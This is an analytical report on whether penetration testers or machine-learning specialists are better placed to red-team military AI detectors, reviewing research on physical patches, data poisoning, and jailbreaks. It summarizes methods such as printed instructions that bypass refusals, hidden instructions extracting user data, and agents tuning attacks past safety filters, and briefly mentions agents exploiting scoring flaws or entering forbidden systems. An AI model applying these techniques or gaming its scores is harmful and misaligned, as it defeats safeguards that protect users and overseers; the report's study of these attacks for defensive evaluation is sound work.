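A real enemy, unlike DARPA's SABER team, doesn't have to attack the AI when something else is easier, so the staffing proposals depend partly on what real attackers do. A cyber red team can imitate them well if they mostly steal passwords and use simple tricks. But if they optimize inputs or poison training data too subtly for ordinary tests to catch, a team that cannot do the same will miss the threat.

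How an attacker reaches a model doesn't determine how much machine learning the attacker must know to make it fail. A physical attack such as throwing a tarpaulin over a truck requires no such knowledge, while an attacker who uses a stolen password to plant a backdoor is carrying out a cyberattack but needs to know a lot about machine learning.

### Phishing pages and spam filters

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known argument that attackers mostly use simple methods. The six researchers came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton. They got the idea shortly after a seminar where several people from industry said that "real attackers guess".

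Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognize fake web pages. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages and found that scammers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo. They note that such techniques have been known for decades.

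This result is weaker because the company supplied pages that its detector was unsure about, which would exclude any page a scammer had optimized until the detector confidently passed it. The incident database has a similar gap, because the victim of a misclassified image usually can't tell how the attacker made it. The researchers acknowledge on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can prove it yet.

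The second case from Apruzzese and colleagues is a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-place team submitted first and the winners last, so counting queries alone would miss much of what the attack required. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time. The research therefore provides little evidence on whether optimization takes less money or time than guessing.

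The contest is also weaker evidence for using cyber red teams than it first appears, because the contestants needed to know phishing even though they didn't need gradients. The equivalent expert for attacking a drone's detector is someone who knows camouflage, and network testers generally don't.

The third case is Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and few messages reach the deep learning at the bottom. The filter's decision is delayed, so a spammer may never learn which layer stopped a message. This makes it very hard to estimate a gradient from the filter's decisions. A small drone probably has fewer layers between its camera and its detector, but an enemy on the ground would also lack feedback because they can't see the operator's alerts.

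Two later papers repeat the conclusion, but both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so they add little independent evidence. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks, "assuming cyber access". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that detect network intrusions.

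Some attacks fall between guessing and computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack a malware detector, but acknowledges that a real adversary might do without them. Such an adversary could try random changes, keep the best one and repeat from there. This is still optimization and needs feedback from the model, but a penetration tester who has fuzzed software would find it familiar.

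### What Microsoft's red team found

Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based techniques need a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide.

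In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed the request, but often complied when they printed the instructions on a picture. In another operation, the team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, inside an AI video service. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made video file to make the service send requests to computers on its internal network. Penetration testers have long looked for this flaw in ordinary websites.

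In a third operation, the team wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. It then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. The team wrote all the prompts by hand.

Of these operations, only the FFmpeg one was ordinary penetration testing. The others required no calculus, but the testers had to know how generative models behave. Someone who knew only networks would have no reason to know, for example, that large models can often follow instructions written in an encoding such as base64, while small models may not be able to. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that because of this difference, testing a small model with encoded instructions would probably waste time.

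Microsoft's team describes lessons and examples but doesn't report how often each method succeeded or compare simple and gradient-based attacks on the same product, so readers can't work out from its paper how much a specialist would have added. The team's operators also chose their own methods, and an enemy might choose differently.

The team argues that real attackers have no reason to use elaborate methods because most models are easy to jailbreak (to talk out of their safety rules). By that reasoning, attackers would turn to harder methods once the easy ones stopped working. Clever wording also doesn't work on the drone's detector, which takes no instructions.

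### Why a count of recorded incidents would mislead

MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public collection of methods for attacking AI systems, with case studies. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, counted 42 case studies in November 2025. Cunningham (2026), who manages the MITRE project that has been expanding ATLAS, announced more case studies in May 2026 and a way to filter techniques by maturity.

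Counting the ATLAS cases by attack route is not a reliable way to find out whether attackers need machine learning skill, because the count would mix what criminals did with what researchers chose to demonstrate. MITRE says the collection draws on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and academic research, although *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, calls the cases "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals". Researchers are likely to demonstrate clever attacks, since simple ones such as guessing a password are hard to publish.

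A fair count of attacks would have to exclude demonstrations and record how the attacker got in separately from the method used against the model. If an intruder steals a password to a training server and deletes some labels, the route is a cyberattack and the method is simple poisoning. Recording this case only as "poisoning" would exaggerate the need for machine learning specialists.

Even a fair count would mostly cover companies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the part of MITRE that runs Cunningham's project, thanked contributors such as JPMorganChase, Siemens and Verizon Business. People who attack these companies are not trying to hide military equipment such as missile launchers. Victims may also keep quiet. At a July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, experts discussed what prevents people from sharing accurate information about AI vulnerabilities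 (CSET, 2023). An armed force would have even stronger reasons for silence, since reporting that an enemy had fooled its drones would encourage the enemy to keep doing it.

### A Jeep under a drone

The most relevant experiment for a military detector comes from RAND, a US research organization. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy hiding a valuable object from US sensors that took photographs, made radar images and intercepted radio signals. They concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies, because there are often cheaper and more practical ways to hide them.

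The study assumed that the enemy would have to change physical objects or signals, because an enemy who could alter images inside US networks could also launch more destructive attacks there. This is reasonable, but it excludes quiet poisoning, so the study can't show whether an intruder would find it useful.

Their first experiment tested how much an attacker needs to know about a model. They trained a small image classifier that was 73% accurate and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. An attacker who knew everything about the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who had neither the training data nor the architecture, and built a substitute model instead, still reduced it to 18%. Secrecy helped the defender only a little. But even the attacker without this knowledge had to gather data and train a model, which takes machine learning skill.

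For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from altitudes of up to 400 feet. They used full knowledge of three detection models to design patches that would defeat them, then printed the patches. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet. Above that, the camera couldn't resolve the pattern.

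If a patch one meter wide stops working at 30 meters, it would have to be more than 16 meters wide, longer than many trucks, to appear the same size in the same camera's image from 500 meters. RAND's researchers estimated that patches would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which may operate from much farther away.

They also argued that hiding a moving vehicle from video is nearly hopeless. If a patch works on 99% of frames, the detector still finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, which is once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. But this calculation treats the frames as independent, and neighboring frames show nearly the same scene, so a patch that works on one will probably work on the next. The detector might miss the vehicle for a full minute and then find it when the drone turns, and that minute could be enough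 for an enemy who only needs to cross a road.

The Jeep test has other limits. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. Designers have also had more than four years since then to improve their patches. Zhang and colleagues caution that success rates depend on the model and attack. Still, their results are a good reason to doubt that a pattern that works on a screen will work in the field.

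### Cruder tricks against radar and radio

Zhang and colleagues also simulated attacks on a model that finds vehicles in radar images. A corner reflector is a cheap metal shape that bounces radar straight back and appears in the image as a bright spot. Putting one on each vehicle lowered the model's average precision, a score for finding and identifying vehicles correctly, from 57% to 32%. Putting them at random places in the scene had no measurable effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%, so the trick might work only until the defender noticed it and retrained the model.

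The last test used a model that identifies speakers in intercepted radio messages. It normally named the right speaker 82% of the time. A gradient-based attack, which adds noise that people can't hear, reduced its accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%.

But this comparison was unfair to the sophisticated attack. Its inventors had designed it to make transcription models write down the wrong words, and RAND's researchers tested it on speaker recognition. An attack designed for the speaker model might have done much better. They mention a newer one that had succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, although mostly in quiet rooms. Of the four kinds of tampering they tested, the gradient-based noise was also the hardest to detect.

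The simple attacks in these tests require radar and radio expertise more than network intrusion skills. Even if simple methods dominate, a cyber red team will need help with some of them.

### What a battlefield decoy would prove

RAND's researchers left decoys to future work, but they pointed out that decoys could cause enough false alarms to occupy the people who check each detection, until the force had to ignore the AI altogether. An enemy can do this with plywood and paint if the detector accepts anything shaped roughly like a launcher.

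Armies used dummy tanks and camouflage nets long before machine-learned detectors existed. If a drone strikes a wooden launcher, the decoy clearly worked, but that doesn't show that anyone designed it to fool a model. It may have fooled a human operator as well. Video released during a war is also a poor sample, because each side chooses what to publish and nobody would think to save footage of a drone flying past a hidden truck.

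The time it takes to notice such failures may be the least predictable part of the response. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with radar in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They expect developers to distribute a software fix within hours once it is ready, and a force to retrain its people within weeks. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck and on how often somebody checks the detector's results.

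States also have different reasons for attacking than criminals do. Scammers whose page fails can move on to another victim, so they have little reason to spend a month on one detector. An army that has to hide a particular missile launcher from one type of drone may be willing to spend a year. Commercial evidence is therefore a better guide to which attacks take little effort than to what a determined enemy would do.

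### Relying on cyber defenses

The National Academies committee expects the Air Force to rely on cyber defenses to restrict many attacks on models, partly because testing has limits. Testers can't try every possible break-in, and the committee considers it intractable to test for every trigger that could activate a backdoor.

This supports a large role for cyber red teams, because if these defenses are the main barrier, someone has to test them. The committee also relies on these defenses when it doubts that attacks needing full access to a model are practical. Yet it noted in 2023 that the department was applying its "zero trust" strategy only to enterprise systems. The strategy requires every user and device to keep proving its identity, and the committee recommended extending it to all the Air Force's AI-enabled systems.

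If the defenses fail, machine learning skill becomes more useful to the enemy, because an intruder with the training photographs and the model file could design a hidden trigger that the testers never tried. The defenses also don't stop an enemy from painting a truck to fool the model. The observation is therefore good evidence about which route matters most, but it doesn't show that an attacker who gets in will stop at simple sabotage.

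### The same two attacks on two systems

Suppose that an enemy wants to hide a truck from the reconnaissance drone. The enemy has a 0.1 chance of breaking into the drone's systems and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of disabling the detector. It also has a 0.5 chance of getting a patch onto the truck without being seen, and the patch then has a 0.3 chance of working. The patch is the better choice, because its overall chance of success is 0.15, compared with 0.09 for breaking into the drone's systems.

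Now suppose the detector runs on a cloud service and searches satellite pictures. Many analysts and contractors have accounts, so the chance of breaking in rises to 0.4. The patch is only a few pixels wide in those pictures, so its chance of working falls to 0.05.

| Attack | Detector on a drone | Cloud-hosted model for satellite pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
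| Physical patch | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |

The intrusion is now more than 14 times as likely to succeed as the patch. On the drone, the intrusion would become more likely to succeed than the patch if the chance of breaking in rose above about 0.17, because 0.17 × 0.9 is roughly 0.15. A single contractor with a weak password might raise the chance that much.

Which attack is better also depends on what the enemy wants. If the enemy has 40 trucks, an intrusion has a 9% chance of hiding all of them, so it hides 3.6 on average (0.09 × 40). Trying to patch ten trucks hides 1.5 on average (0.15 × 10). But an enemy with one important truck to move tonight would still prefer the patch, which has a 15% chance of hiding that truck, compared with 9% for the intrusion.

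None of this shows how much machine learning skill the enemy needs. Suppose a plain camouflage net has a 0.9 chance of getting onto the truck, because soldiers often put nets on trucks, and a 0.2 chance of then hiding the truck from the detector. Its overall chance of success is 0.18, which is higher than the optimized patch's. Similarly, the intruder might raise the alert threshold instead of planting a backdoor. That could work for one mission, though a well-made backdoor might last for months.

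### Evidence that would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from objects that enemies have used. If soldiers recover a painted panel, testers can photograph it on a truck and measure how much it lowers the detector's score. They can repeat the test with ordinary camouflage in the same colors and with random patterns of the same size. If the recovered panel lowers the score far more than any of these, somebody probably optimized it. To catch an attack designed on a substitute model, testers should repeat the comparison on several other detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues have called for research on this kind of forensic work.

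Investigators also need the images, because a drone that stores only its alerts has no record of the trucks it missed. If it kept a random sample of all its frames, investigators could check some of them and find failures that triggered no alert. They would then have to separate enemy action from ordinary causes such as snow or blur, as Apruzzese and colleagues had to do with unfamiliar web pages.

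Experiments could measure how much machine learning skill adds to an attack. A test organization could hide the same trucks from the same detector with nets, crude paint and optimized patterns, and record the money and working hours each method took. A pattern that hides twice as many trucks as a net may not be worth six months of a specialist's time. Cyber red teams could also record, in every assessment of a system that contains a model, whether they could have reached the training data or the model file. Twenty such assessments would give a rough estimate of the chance of access, which could replace the invented figure in the example above.

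Intelligence about enemy programs would help show whether future attacks are likely to involve machine learning skill. The most telling signs would be an enemy studying captured drones in a laboratory, buying aerial photographs as training data, or recruiting people who know how to attack models. Governments would probably classify such findings, so the people planning the tests might have a good answer long before anyone else does.

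## Whether penetration testers can learn to attack models

If enemies use machine learning against military detectors, the testers who imitate them need to be able to do the same. How hard this is to learn depends on the task. Running a published attack with a ready-made tool takes much less skill than adapting an attack to an unfamiliar system. Inventing a new attack, or working out why one has failed, takes even more skill.

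A penetration tester who can program could probably learn to run a published attack on the drone's detector in a few days. Learning to adapt an attack would probably take months of study and practice for someone who has never trained a model. Learning to judge why an attack failed may take years, and even researchers at leading conferences have mistaken weak attacks for strong defenses.

These times are rough estimates. The studies of practitioners and students mostly measure what people already know, not how fast they learn.

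### What practitioners knew

In 2020, few organizations had anyone who understood attacks on models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews at 28 organizations, including ten in cybersecurity and four in government. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organization. Only five organizations said they had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. The paper gives the number without the right tools as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, both nearly nine in ten.

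Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries already resisted attacks on models, perhaps because large companies had published the libraries. One analyst, who worried mainly about phishing emails and malware, thought such attacks looked "futuristic".

These people might have been able to learn about such attacks, but they had had little reason to. None of the organizations chose physical attacks as the greatest threat to its business, and Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had no physical equipment such as cars or drones. A military red team would have a much stronger reason to study physical attacks.

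Machine learning practitioners had the opposite gap. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy" (2023). *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that study as finding that a key barrier was practitioners' lack of exposure to adversarial machine learning and its tools. This is another reason for a specialist cell to be selective when hiring machine learning engineers.

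Larger surveys have measured attitudes more than ability. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived the threats. Training may therefore make people take the attacks more seriously, but the survey can't show whether training would help people carry them out.

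Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals. They concluded that people with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to retrain cyber teams, but the evidence is very weak. The sample is small, and the item used to measure concern appears in the printed questionnaire as a statement that machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". The question number may be a misprint. If it isn't, the survey measured how important people think machine learning is rather than how much they worry about attacks on it.

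### Fifteen students and a chatbot

In the same paper, Kakkad and colleagues gave two tasks to 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten specialized in information security and two in artificial intelligence. Nearly all had played capture-the-flag games, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden code. Through these games, nine had learned about attacks on websites, but only one about adversarial machine learning.

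Twelve students completed the warm-up, which was to feed sentences to a simple text classifier until it recognized six categories of product with at least 80% confidence. Nobody succeeded at the harder task of poisoning a bakery's chatbot, which learned from its customers' messages, so that it confused one kind of cookie with another product.

This is the most direct test here of whether people with a security background can attack a model, but its poor results are weak evidence against retraining. The students had only 15 minutes for each task and no training beforehand, so the test shows what they could work out on the spot, not what they could learn. The sample is also small. If each student had an 18% chance of solving the poisoning task, there would be a 5% chance that all 15 failed (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05). There was no comparison group of machine learning students, so the task may have been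 too hard for anyone in the time allowed.

When planning training, a red team can't rely on beginners to know how much more they need to learn. About half the students thought 15 minutes was long enough for the poisoning task, although none of them had solved it. Those who wanted more time suggested an average of 30 minutes.

### What competitions show

Competitions give people more time, and some attract thousands of attempts. The company Dreadnode owns Crucible, an online platform where anyone can practice attacking AI systems. Dreadnode's paper *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users over 400 days on 30 Crucible challenges that involved language models.

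Only about 2% of queries succeeded, and 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. However, when users took on a challenge, they eventually solved it 48.8% of the time. Persistence clearly helped. One user needed 614 requests to make a chatbot reveal the contents of a hidden database table. Penetration testers are used to failing hundreds of times before something works, so they may do better at this than one would expect from their knowledge of models.

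Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. A penetration tester who writes scripts every day would therefore seem to have an advantage, though the comparison partly measures persistence. In their initial sorting, Mulla and colleagues labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so a user who gave up after five requests usually counted as a manual failure. People who write scripts may also be more skilled to begin with.

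The analysis sorts users by how they behaved, not by profession, so it can't show how penetration testers compared with machine learning researchers. Crucible hosted official events at the 2024 Black Hat security conference and for GovTech Singapore, so many users probably came from security. But these challenges involved typing prompts to a language model, and someone who was good at them might not know how to hide a truck from a drone.

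Contests to evade detectors are closer to the drone problem. The 2021 phishing contest, where two of the leading teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing, also had a malware track. Contestants in that track altered malicious programs to get past learned detectors while keeping the programs working. Penetration testers who know how such programs are built start with an advantage. These contests are good evidence that security people can fool models in a field they already know, but most of them don't know camouflage.

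The entrants in all of these competitions also volunteered, and people who expect to do badly tend not to enter. A military training program, by contrast, would have to teach many of the people a red team already employs.

### What a toolkit automates

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began at IBM, collects many published attacks and defenses. Counterfit, which Microsoft released in 2021, lets users run attacks from libraries like this one through a command line, which penetration testers already use. With either tool, a tester can choose an attack and limit how much it changes the input. The software then calculates the changes and records whether they worked.

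This removes much of the mathematics, but the tester still has to connect the tool to the target. For the drone, the tester has to write code that converts a camera frame into the format the detector expects and converts the detector's boxes into a result the attack can use. If the tester defines success as the disappearance of any box, the tool may report success when the detector misses a bush but still finds the truck.

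A tool also contains its designer's assumptions about the attacker. CSET reviewed 23 AI red-teaming tools and related resources and described these assumptions as a built-in threat model. For example, a tool that tests whether a malicious outsider can trick an office assistant into leaking email doesn't test whether the assistant might delete important files during ordinary use. Many of these tools are for language models, but the same problem arises with detectors. If a tool is designed around an attacker who can edit stored pictures, a detector could resist the tool's attack and still miss a truck that an attacker has painted.

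CSET's review distinguishes tools that run a fixed set of tests from frameworks that testers can customize. The fixed tools are easier to use but allow little change to the threat model. To use the frameworks, a team has to provide the test data and write some of the code. Teams that can't program well are limited to the interface the designer provided, even if it doesn't suit their threat model. Cyber red teams usually include people who can program, so they should be able to use the frameworks, though they would still need to know which assumptions to change.

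More than half of the tools CSET reviewed could use an AI model to judge the results, but CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgments were. This is less of a problem for the drone, because a tester can check whether the detector found a truck. It matters more if the system describes a scene in words and somebody has to decide whether the description is dangerously wrong.

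### Military training and work roles

The Department of Defense already has job categories for some of this work. Its Cyber Workforce Framework, which defines cyber and AI jobs, lists the AI test and evaluation specialist separately from the vulnerability assessment analyst, who conducts penetration tests. In December 2025, the Army also announced a new specialty for AI and machine learning officers.

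A job category helps the department recruit and track people, but it doesn't show that they can attack a model. An AI test specialist might spend a whole career measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures, while a penetration tester might learn to design adversarial patches without changing job title. The department would have to test people on the attacks themselves to find out how many can carry them out.

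In 2020, Google researchers published a self-study course on evaluating robustness, in which students break deliberately simplified defenses. A cyber team could start with this course and then practice on the models that the department's AI office was to supply.

Practice on a real detector matters because course exercises can give a misleading impression of skill. The clearest evidence of this comes from tests of AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task.

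### AI agents as machine learning specialists

A penetration tester may not have to learn all the machine learning if an AI agent can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* tested agents on the 24 exercises from Google's course and on 51 implementations of image defenses from research papers. An agent received the defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images so that the classifier misclassified them. It passed if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

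The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Exercise scores were also a poor measure of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 75% and 79% on the exercises, but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus 30%. Human trainees could show the same pattern, so a red team that certified its members on tidy exercises might learn little about how well they would handle a drone's software.

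An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defenses, failed on 40 of the 51. In 20 of those cases, it couldn't get the defense running in the form the attack needed, which is mostly a programming problem. In nine more, it got the defense running but couldn't obtain a gradient. In the other 11, it obtained a gradient but couldn't turn it into a successful attack. When the gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never found the right fix.

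A good programmer could help with the first 20 failures, even without knowing much about machine learning, so a penetration tester and an agent might do better together than either alone. The last group is harder because the tester has to recognize that the gradient is misleading. In the March tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses that used an old version of a popular machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. This problem is not unique to research code, since military software can stay in use for many years.

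These agents are now well over a year old, so their scores are best read as a minimum. In March 2025, running an agent already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, so a red team could afford to run one against every new version of a detector.

Agents also did well on a wider range of attacks. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 70 challenges from Crucible, including 12 on evasion, one on model extraction and one on data poisoning. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 at least once in ten tries and succeeded in 46.9% of all its runs. A red team with a copy of the detector can let the agent try ten times, but if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the success rate of a single run matters more.

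Dawson and colleagues report that models solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times as fast as people. That figure may overstate the models' advantage. In Dreadnode's separate analysis of human users, the time to a solution included breaks, even overnight ones. If the benchmark measured human time the same way, much of the gap may be time people spent away from the challenges. Most of the challenges were also public, so the models' training data may have included solutions.

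By 2026, AI agents could improve on published attacks against language models. In *Claudini*, the best attack designed by an agent got past a safety filter on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against another model, trained to resist manipulation, agents raised the success rate from 82% to 100%. The agents mainly recombined and tuned published methods, and rarely came up with new ideas.

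This suggests that an agent can now do much of the work of adapting an attack, and some of the work of inventing one, at least when it has full access to the model and a clear score to improve. But people still had to decide what the score should measure and keep some test cases hidden from the agent. The researchers also allowed for a person to step in if an agent started to exploit flaws in the scoring. A tester with no machine learning experience might not notice this. On the drone, for example, an agent might score well by covering the truck with a pattern too large for an enemy to transport.

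### How much an agent's failure tells a tester

An agent's failed attack can mislead testers just as a person's can, but they can estimate how much weight to give it. Suppose experience with similar systems suggests that there is an 80% chance that the detector is fragile. The team uses an agent that breaks 37% of fragile detectors, and the attack fails. The chance that the detector is fragile is now

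(0.8 × 0.63)/(0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2) ≈ 0.72.

The agent's failure to break the detector lowers the estimated probability that the detector is fragile only from 80% to 72%, so the team should not tell the drone's owner that it is safe. If the agent broke 90% of fragile detectors, the same failure would lower the estimate to about 29%. A failed attack is therefore more informative when the agent is better, even if the team doesn't fully understand how the agent works.

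However, the team needs to know how often the agent succeeds on systems like the drone. A success rate on small image classifiers may not apply to a detector of moving vehicles seen from the air. Someone with machine learning skill would have to test the agent on practice detectors with known weaknesses. A central group could do this once for all the red teams.

Heavy use of agents could also reduce the number of people who learn to judge a failed attack. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation can limit opportunities to expand and strengthen the human workforce, and should support people's judgment instead of replacing it. Routine attacks are good practice for beginners. If an agent does them all, a red team may have nobody ready to take over when the agent fails. Trainees could repeat some of the agent's attacks by hand,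 but this would use some of the time the agent saved.

### AI agents as intruders

Agents could also help machine learning specialists break into systems. A specialist who can design a backdoor but can't reach the training server might ask an agent to find a way in. If that worked reliably, a specialist cell would depend less on the overworked cyber red teams.

Several groups test agents on simulated networks, including the UK AI Security Institute and a group from Canada's National Research Council and the University of Windsor. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving from one computer to another inside a network. It compared agents that worked entirely alone, agents that first wrote their own plan, and agents that followed a human expert's plan. This comparison is useful for staffing. If agents do well only with an expert's plan, a machine learning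 specialist would still need a penetration tester to write it, but might not if agents do just as well alone.

An agent that succeeds on a simulated network may still be unable to replace an intruder on a real test. A specialist without intrusion experience may not realize that the agent is about to enter a forbidden system, and would still lack the cyber teams' permission to attack live networks. The most realistic early use of the agent is on a closed range, where the specialist could try out a whole attack before asking a cyber team to repeat the intrusion on the real network.

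If agents become good at both kinds of work, the difference between a retrained cyber team and a specialist cell will shrink, because either could use agents for the skills it lacks. Team members would then mainly have to choose the right attack, supervise the agents and decide whether to believe the results. Cyber testers have more experience of supervising an attack, while machine learning specialists are better at noticing when an attack on a model has gone wrong.

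### An experiment to compare the teams

The comparison missing from SABER could also answer this question if the organizers gave the same system to four groups: cyber testers without extra training, cyber testers who have taken a course, machine learning specialists, and mixed teams. They would have to allow every group the same AI agents or ban agents entirely, because a good agent could hide the difference between the groups.

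The comparison between trained and untrained cyber testers would be the most reliable, because the organizers could choose at random who takes the course, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Differences in talent could distort the other comparisons, since the organizers can't randomly assign people to become machine learning researchers.

The test should record each step of a team's attempt, as well as whether the team fools the detector. A team might fail because it can't reach the model, can't design an attack once it does, or designs one that doesn't work outdoors, and the record would show which skill was missing. The organizers could also give some teams a specialist's written plan, as Mamun and colleagues did with agents. If untrained testers succeeded with the plan but not without it, they would need a specialist's advice more than a long course.

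The organizers should also test each team's judgment by having it examine a few detectors on its own and say which are fragile. Some of the detectors should have a weakness that standard tools miss, and others should have resisted every attack a panel of specialists could devise. The organizers should count false alarms as well as missed weaknesses, because a team that calls every detector fragile would catch all the weak ones but also send developers to fix problems that nobody had shown to exist.

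Such an experiment would need a lot of teams. Suppose that untrained cyber teams succeed 40% of the time and trained ones 70%. The organizers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. Four groups would take 168 teams. With four people per team and two weeks per test, that comes to 1,344 weeks of work, or about 29 years of one person's time. Comparing every group with every other while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% would take about 66 teams per group.

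This helps explain why there is little evidence. Few armed forces could spare 42 cyber red teams for a trial, and there may not be enough specialists in attacks on models to form another 42 teams. A smaller trial, with 12 teams in each group, could easily be inconclusive. If five untrained teams and eight trained ones succeeded, a difference at least that large would occur about 41% of the time by chance if the training had no effect.

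The organizers could reduce the number of teams by having each one attack several detectors. Each team's results would be correlated, because a strong team tends to do well against every detector. If each team attacked six detectors and the correlation between its results was 0.3, the six results would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones (6/(1 + 5 × 0.3)), and each group would need about 18 teams instead of 42. The detectors would have to be different enough that a team couldn't reuse its first attack.

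They could also use a more detailed score than success or failure, such as the share of passes on which each team hides the truck. A team that hides it on 45% of passes and one that hides it on 5% might both count as failures under a 50% threshold, although their skills are very different. More detailed scores would usually allow a smaller trial, if the organizers flew enough passes to measure them accurately.

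A small trial could still be informative if the results were extreme. If all 12 trained cyber teams succeeded, the true success rate would be at least about 78% at 95% confidence, which would be strong evidence that penetration testers can learn this work. If all 12 failed on a detector that specialists regularly broke, the department would have good reason to change the course or hire specialists before retraining anyone else.
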